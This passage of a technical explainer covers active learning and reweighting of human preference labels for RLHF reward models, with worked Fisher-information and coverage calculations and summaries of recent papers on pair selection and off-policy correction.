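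With comparisons, the choice of environment also matters because it determines which clips raters can compare. A developer who expects real boxes to tip over should adjust the simulator until some simulated boxes tip over too, so that raters can compare those clips with the others.

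## Choosing and reweighting the comparisons that people label

A developer can generate far more pairs of outputs than people can label. In active learning, the developer trains the reward model on the labels collected so far, uses its predictions to choose the next batch of pairs for raters to label, and repeats. A developer who already has the labels can still reweight them so that the pairs most like the deployed outputs count for more in training. Unlike choosing pairs, reweighting doesn't change what information the labels contain.

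### Three rules for choosing the next pair

Uncertainty sampling picks the pair for which the model's predicted probability that people prefer one output over the other is closest to 0.5. A prediction near 0.5 can mean that the model hasn't learned which output people prefer, or that it has correctly learned that people are evenly split. Another label is much more useful in the first case.

Information gain distinguishes the two cases. It requires several reward models that all fit the existing labels, and it measures how much they disagree:

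information gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

H is entropy, which measures the uncertainty of a yes-or-no outcome. It is 1 bit when the probability is 50% and 0 when the outcome is certain. Suppose one model gives the first output in a pair a 90% chance of winning and another gives it 10%. The average is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, but each model's prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the gain is 0.53 bits. If both models predict 50%, the gain is zero. Uncertainty sampling would rate these two pairs equally because the average prediction is 50% for both.

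D-optimal design comes from the statistics of experiments. It treats the reward as a weighted sum of features, as in the logistic regression from Liu and colleagues' statistical survey. Write z for the difference between the two outputs' features and p for the predicted probability that the first output wins. The Fisher information is then a sum over the labelled pairs:

F = Σ p(1 − p) zzᵀ

Here zzᵀ is the matrix of products of z's entries. The more information F contains about a combination of weights, the more precisely the labels determine it. D-optimal design picks the pairs that maximize the determinant of F, which shrinks the overall region of plausible weights. This favours close calls, through the factor p(1 − p), and pairs that differ in ways the earlier pairs did not, through zzᵀ.

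### An example with two features

Suppose the two features are substance and length. Before training, both weights are zero, so p is 0.5 for every pair and p(1 − p) is 0.25. In each easy pair, one answer has one more unit of each feature than the other, so z = (1, 1). In the hard pair that matters in deployment, one answer has one more unit of substance but one less unit of length, so z = (1, −1).

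With 100 easy pairs, and a semicolon separating the rows of each matrix,

F = 25 × [1 1; 1 1] = [25 25; 25 25]

The rows are identical, so F has no inverse and the variance of the hard pair's score difference is infinite. As in the earlier example with correctness and length, the easy labels determine only the sum of the two weights.

We now replace 20 of the easy pairs with pairs of equally long answers that differ in substance, so that z = (1, 0). People can still judge these bridging pairs, which separate substance from length, two features that go together in the easy pairs.

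F = 20 × [1 1; 1 1] + 5 × [1 0; 0 0] = [25 20; 20 20]

The variance for a pair t is tᵀF⁻¹t, which is 0.85 for the hard pair. If the 20 replacements are hard pairs instead, F is [25 15; 15 25] and the hard pair's variance is 0.20.

| Labels | Variance, hard pair | Variance, easy pair |
|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | infinite | 0.04 |
| 80 easy, 20 bridging | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 33 easy, 67 bridging | 0.36 | 0.12 |
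| 80 easy, 20 hard | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Giving up 20 easy labels barely hurts performance on easy pairs. Bridging labels help less than hard ones because they provide the weight on length only indirectly. The model learns the weight on substance from the bridging pairs, learns the sum of the two weights from the easy pairs, and must subtract to get the weight on length. Any error in the weight on substance therefore also causes an error in the weight on length.

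The problem with the 100 easy pairs also occurs with more than two features. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) shows that if the labelled pairs miss a direction that other pairs in the pool contain, a different set of weights predicts every label equally well but reverses the preference in at least one of those other pairs. With a real reward model, the labelled pairs can miss many more directions. The language model LLaMA 7B, for example, represents a text with 4,096 features.

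### Tests on conversations and simulated robots

Zhao and Jun compared rules for choosing pairs on Anthropic's HH data, in which people compared assistant responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. They left the language model Gemma 2 2B unchanged and trained only a final layer, so the reward was a weighted sum of features, as in the example. They had each rule choose pairs in batches of 50 and averaged the results over 50 runs.

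Besides random choice, uncertainty sampling and D-optimal design, they tested two rules based on a confidence interval for each pair's score difference. One, called APO, picks the pair with the widest interval. The other, selective sampling, goes through the pairs in random order and takes the first whose interval extends below a small threshold. Their own rule looks for the pair whose interval extends furthest past zero, because that is where the sign of the difference is most in doubt:

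remaining uncertainty = half the interval's width − |estimated difference|

These three invented pairs show how the rules differ:

| Estimated difference | Half-width | Remaining uncertainty | Rule that picks this pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | APO |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Zhao and Jun's rule |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | Uncertainty sampling |

The first pair has the widest interval, but its winner is already clear. The third is almost a tie, and the model already has a precise estimate of it.

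Zhao and Jun's rule consistently produced the most accurate reward models on held-out HH pairs. D-optimal design did well early but then improved little, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and eventually came close to Zhao and Jun's rule. They also used the trained reward models to choose among eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, with two larger reward models as judges. Their rule again beat all five alternatives, though some differences were small enough to be due to chance.

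An experiment with artificial data shows that uncertainty sampling can reduce coverage by concentrating on the pairs that are hardest for the model. The pool had 60 pairs with large score differences in varied directions and 40 near-ties that all tested the same additional direction. Uncertainty sampling used most of its labels on the near-ties. Even after 20,000 labels, it had identified the winner with confidence in far fewer pairs than the other rules had.

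Zhao and Jun also proved that their rule can have a large advantage over APO. In their example, each pair tests a different feature, and one of the pairs is nearly a tie. If there are 100 features and the near-tie has a score difference of 0.1, settling every pair takes on the order of 10,000 labels under APO and 200 under their rule, ignoring constants and logarithms. APO needs more because it keeps spreading labels over all the pairs, including those it has already settled.

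The HH experiment doesn't test transfer to harder items, because the test pairs came from the same collection as the training pairs. The labels also existed beforehand, so nobody had to judge the pairs that the rules selected.

Using information gain is difficult in practice because it needs many plausible reward models. A common solution is to train several networks separately. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) instead trains one network briefly, records how its weights move, and finds the 200 directions that best describe the movement. It then represents uncertainty about the weights as a normal distribution over positions along these directions. An extended Kalman filter, a method engineers use to track moving objects from noisy measurements, updates the distribution after each label. For a network with 5,000 weights,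 using 200 directions reduces the covariance matrix from 25 million entries to 40,000.

Zhou and Biyik tested this on 12 simulated control tasks with 60 computer-labelled comparisons each. Overall, their approach predicted new labels at least as well as four other ways of representing uncertainty, and it took about a fifth of the time needed to train five separate networks. Of the selection rules they tried, only information gain did at least as well as random choice with all five methods. But the choice of method made little difference to the policies trained on the learned rewards. None of the methods fitted labels from crowdworkers well, which Zhou and Biyik attribute to differences in the workers' preferences. They are unsure whether their approach would work for reward models as large as modern language models.

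### Reducing the uncertainty that matters

All these rules reduce uncertainty about the reward model in general or about the pairs in the pool. A developer cares about the deployed outputs, whose scores may depend on only some of the model's weights.

If the earlier example had a third feature, tone, that differed in none of the 80 easy and 20 bridging pairs, the labels would contain no information about its weight. D-optimal design would choose a pair that differs only in tone, because labelling it raises the determinant of F from zero. Information gain would also favour such a pair. But if the deployed pairs never differ in tone, the label is useless, and the variance for the hard pair stays at 0.85.

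*Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (Giordani, Even et al., 2026) tests a rule designed to avoid this waste. Treatments for Parkinson's disease can improve one symptom and worsen another, so comparing two drugs requires judging which overall result is better. Each result consists of 13 scores for symptoms such as tremor, hallucinations and poor sleep. A clinician compares pairs of results, and a model learns from these comparisons how the clinician weighs the scores.

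The goal is to estimate the probability that a patient's result on one drug would be preferable to a similar patient's result on the other. The targeted rule picks the comparison expected to give the most information about this probability, averaged over the patients who need treatment. A comparison scores zero if its answer is unrelated to this probability, however uncertain the model is about the answer.

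The researchers compared the targeted rule with random choice and two forms of information gain, one about the whole preference model and the other about the labels of individual pairs of treatment results. The table shows the squared error (multiplied by 1,000) in the estimated probability when the two drugs had strongly different effects.

| What the rule tries to learn | 40 comparisons | 80 | 120 | 150 |
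|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (random choice) | 29.4 | 24.3 | 13.7 | 11.3 |
| The whole preference model | 29.4 | 18.3 | 7.0 | 3.4 |
| Labels of individual target pairs | 20.5 | 6.6 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| The treatment effect | 13.4 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

After 40 comparisons, choosing comparisons to learn the whole preference model worked no better than choosing them at random. After 80, its error was 14 times that of the targeted rule. Most of the improvement came from targeting the right pairs, and targeting their average rather than each pair individually helped further. When the two drugs had nearly the same effects, the three rules did about equally well, because the probability was close to 50% whatever the clinician preferred.

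A simulated clinician weighed the scores by a fixed formula, and the researchers generated the patients' results partly from a model, so the size of the gain may be different with real clinicians. The basic idea applies directly to reward models, because a developer can usually collect outputs from deployment without labeling them, and those outputs are enough to define the target. Giordani and colleagues warn that the learned preferences may be less accurate for groups that are rare in the target population, so a developer who expects the mix of tasks to change should aim at a broader target.

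### Informative pairs that people can't judge

Labels are often less trustworthy for the pairs that the selection rules favour most, but the rules treat all labels as equally trustworthy. In *DAPPER*, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) showed five people 105 pairs of videos of a four-legged robot and asked which robot's posture was closer to that in a reference video. People could always decide when the difference was large, but answered "can't decide" about 60% of the time for the pairs with the smallest difference. When they did choose on these pairs, they were still right more than 80% of the time.

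A "can't decide" option preserves a lot of information. Suppose raters can judge only 40% of the selected pairs. If they guess on the rest and the developer can't identify the guesses, each label provides 0.4², or 16%, of the Fisher information of a reliable label on a close call, so a hundred pairs provide as much information as 16 reliable labels. If raters can skip the pairs they can't judge, the same hundred pairs provide 40 reliable labels.

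DAPPER goes further by producing behaviour that is easier to compare. Training a robot from preferences usually means comparing clips from a single policy that changes gradually, so the clips tend to look alike. DAPPER trains a new policy from scratch after every update of the reward model and compares it with earlier policies. A second network, the discriminator, learns from previous answers which pairs people can tell apart. Its prediction is part of the reward for the next policy:

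reward = 0.4 × preference reward + 0.6 × discriminability

Training therefore favours behaviour that people like and can distinguish from what they have already seen.

Kadokawa and colleagues counted how many questions each method needed to reach the target behaviour, using a simulated annotator that couldn't judge a pair if the difference was below a threshold. They tried three thresholds based on the human test, and DAPPER needed the fewest questions at each one. At the highest threshold, the version without the discriminability reward needed more than three times as many questions as DAPPER, and the standard method hadn't reached the target behaviour after 2,000. DAPPER also beat the standard method when the annotator could judge every pair, so part of its advantage comes from more varied behaviour.

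Little of the advantage can come from choosing among existing pairs. DAPPER is more likely to select earlier policies that are easier to distinguish from the new one, but the settings in these experiments made the most distinguishable policy at most 0.1% more likely to be chosen than the least distinguishable.

Choosing pairs with clear differences also has a drawback, because the model may already predict their labels well. When it gives the better output a 95% chance of winning, p(1 − p) is about 0.05, a fifth of its value at p = 0.5. The most useful pairs are therefore those that people can judge but the model can't yet predict. Bridging pairs often fit this description. For example, a model trained on the easy pairs may not be able to predict which of two equally long answers is better, even though a rater can tell at once.

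DAPPER's approach may not work for expert tasks. A robot's posture is visible, so larger differences are easier to see, but two proofs can differ greatly in quality and still look equally good to a rater. A generator rewarded for proofs that raters can tell apart would produce proofs with obvious mistakes, and labels on those would do little to help a reward model detect subtle mistakes. Treating "can't decide" as a tie would also be wrong for two proofs that differ in quality, because one is better.

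### Reweighting labels after collection

If new labels are too expensive, a developer can give more weight to the existing ones that best represent deployment. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, do this for the shift that reinforcement learning itself causes. The comparisons contain outputs of the original language model, but the reward model has to score the outputs of a model that changes throughout training. Each pair of outputs a and b gets the importance weight

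w = [new(a) × new(b)] / [old(a) × old(b)]

where "new" and "old" are the probabilities that the current and original models give to an output. If the current model is twice as likely to write a and three times as likely to write b, the pair counts six times. With enough data, minimizing the weighted loss gives the same reward model as collecting new comparisons of the current model's outputs.

Weighting matters most when the reward model is too simple to be accurate everywhere, because the weights determine where it is accurate. Ackermann and colleagues illustrate this with a bumpy reward over two dimensions and a reward model with only four hidden units. With standard training, the policy stopped improving as it moved away from the original data. When the reward model was retrained with new weights, the policy kept improving and came close to the best possible result in three rounds.

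The language-model experiments used the design of Gao and colleagues, in which one reward model replaces human raters. That reward model labelled about 278,000 pairs and also judged how often the trained models' outputs beat reference answers.

| Language model and task | Standard RL (%) | Three rounds with reweighting (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9 | 73.6 |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3 | 75.4 |
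| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9 | 79.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5 | 89.6 |
| Pythia 1B, short chat | 21.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, short chat | 66.1 | 69.5 |

The results were similar when GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the summaries, with a rise from 57.0% to 70.4%. Retraining the reward model twice added less than a fifth to the total training time.

Most of the improvement probably came from the method's change to the KL penalty, not from the weights. Standard training penalizes distance from the original model, while this method penalizes distance from the model at the end of the previous round. In one run with Pythia 1B, changing the penalty alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. The rest of the method added only 4.2 points, bringing it to 71.7%. That gain is small for a single run, since the results of standard training had a standard deviation of 2.7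 points across three runs.

The weights were almost equal. Raw importance weights vary enormously, so Ackermann and colleagues replaced the old model's probability with a mixture of the old and new models' probabilities and raised the ratio to the power of 0.001. As a result, no weight can exceed 1.0023, and a pair that the new model is a million times less likely to write than the old one still gets a weight of 0.986. Four other settings gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.3%, with no clear trend as the weights became less equal. None of the reported ablations retrained the reward model with equal weights, so some of the remaining gain may come from the retraining rather than the weights.

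Even exact weights can't make up for outputs that are missing from the dataset. Language models give every possible text some probability, so the ratio always exists. But if the original model produces a certain kind of output once in a million attempts, a dataset of 278,000 pairs probably contains no example to reweight.

### How much coverage costs

The effect of uneven coverage is easiest to see with just two kinds of item. Suppose 90% of the labels are on easy items and 10% on hard ones, but deployment has 20% easy and 80% hard items. Importance weighting counts each easy label 0.2/0.9, or 0.22, times and each hard label 0.8/0.1, or 8, times. With p for each kind's share of the labels and q for its share of deployment,

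Σ q²/p = 0.2²/0.9 + 0.8²/0.1 = 6.44

Dividing the number of labels by this sum gives the effective sample size. A thousand labels are about as informative as 155 collected in the right proportions, because the 100 hard labels now carry most of the weight.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a related bound for reward models trained without weights:

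average deployment error ≤ C × root mean squared error on the labelled distribution

C is the square root of Σ q²/p, or 2.54 in this example. The table shows how C changes with the share of labels on hard items.

| Labels on hard items (%) | Σ q²/p | C | Effective sample size of 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | infinite | 0 |
| 1 | 64.0 | 8.0 | 16 |
| 10 | 6.44 | 2.54 | 155 |
| 30 | 2.19 | 1.48 | 457 |
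| 50 | 1.36 | 1.17 | 735 |
| 80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1,000 |

Adding hard labels makes the most difference when there are few of them. Raising their share from 1% to 10% cuts C by more than two thirds, while raising it from 50% to 80% hardly changes C.

Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and the root mean squared error on the labelled distribution is 0.1. The bound then allows an average error of up to 0.25 in deployment. This worst case occurs if the reward model scores every hard item about 0.32 too high and every easy item about 0.01 too high. The error is small on the labelled distribution because only a tenth of the items there are hard.

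Optimization adds a second shift. Tang and colleagues show that C is at most the product of two factors, one for the change in tasks and one for the change in outputs. For best-of-n, the second factor is n/√(2n − 1) if no two outputs have the same score, which is 2.9 for n = 16. If easy and hard refer to tasks, the product is 7.3, and the bound allows an average error of 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. This guarantee is too weak to be of much practical use, though the actual error may be much smaller.

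A developer also can't calculate the bound from comparisons alone, because it depends on the reward model's error relative to the true reward. The bound gives no explicit rule for dividing a labelling budget either, but it does show that collecting labels closer to the deployment distribution can bring improvements that fitting the existing labels better can't.

With no hard labels, the sum is infinite and reweighting can't help. In the earlier example, the two rows of F would stay identical however the 100 easy pairs were weighted. A reward model may still work on hard items when the bound is infinite. In Sun and colleagues' experiments on mathematics, reward models trained only on easy problems were useful on hard ones. The bound doesn't account for such transfer because it assumes nothing about what easy and hard items have in common.

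### Dividing the budget between easy, bridging and hard items

The two calculations give different results for bridging items. With 80 easy labels and 20 bridging labels, the coverage bound gives no guarantee about hard items. In the Fisher information calculation, those labels reduce the variance for the hard pair from infinity to 0.85, but this assumes that the same weights on substance and length apply to hard items. How many bridging items to label therefore depends on how much the developer trusts that assumption.

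Labels on easy comparisons reach diminishing returns sooner than labels on hard ones. Once the reward model reliably predicts the easy labels, it learns little from more of them, so the money is better spent elsewhere.

Ordinary raters are best used to label bridging pairs, which separate features that usually go together in the easy pairs. A developer can find such features and collect pairs that separate them, such as short correct answers against long wrong ones on questions with known answers. Developers can also build bridging pairs from hard material. If they insert a false step into a proof that experts have already checked, they know the label without asking a rater. A few such pairs may be enough, since a handful of target pairs often sufficed in Clymer and colleagues' tests, though not for length.

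Hard labels provide the most information per label, but they cost more and are more often wrong. In the two-feature example, 100 easy and bridging labels in the best ratio (about one to two) determine the hard pair as precisely as 11 hard labels. A reliable hard label is therefore worth buying for this purpose if it costs less than nine times as much as an ordinary one. Random mistakes lower this limit, and mistakes with a pattern do more harm. If 20% of the hard labels are flipped at random, each provides only 36% of the information, and the limit falls to about three times the cost of an ordinary label.

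Hase and colleagues assume that hard labels cost twice as much as easy ones and are wrong twice as often. Under those assumptions, hard labels would still be the better purchase in this example, yet easy labels often did better in their experiments. Their language model could draw on pretraining, whereas the model in the example learns only from the labels. A developer can find out which case is closer to their own by training on easy and bridging labels first and testing on a small set of trusted hard ones.

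If the reward model does well on that test, more hard labels may be unnecessary. If it fails, the developer can use the errors to identify which features still need separating, and collect bridging pairs for those. If no bridging pair exists, for example because only an expert could recognize the error, the developer should spend the remaining budget on expert labels for the hard items most like those in deployment. Within each group, a targeted selection rule can rank pairs by how much they are expected to reduce uncertainty about the deployed outputs per dollar, allowing for the chance that the rater can't judge them.

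The hard test items should be a random sample of deployed outputs. A selection rule picks unusual pairs, and accuracy on those would misrepresent accuracy in use. If accuracy is 70%, a test with 100 pairs has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a serious failure, but not to choose between two reward models whose accuracies differ by two or three points.
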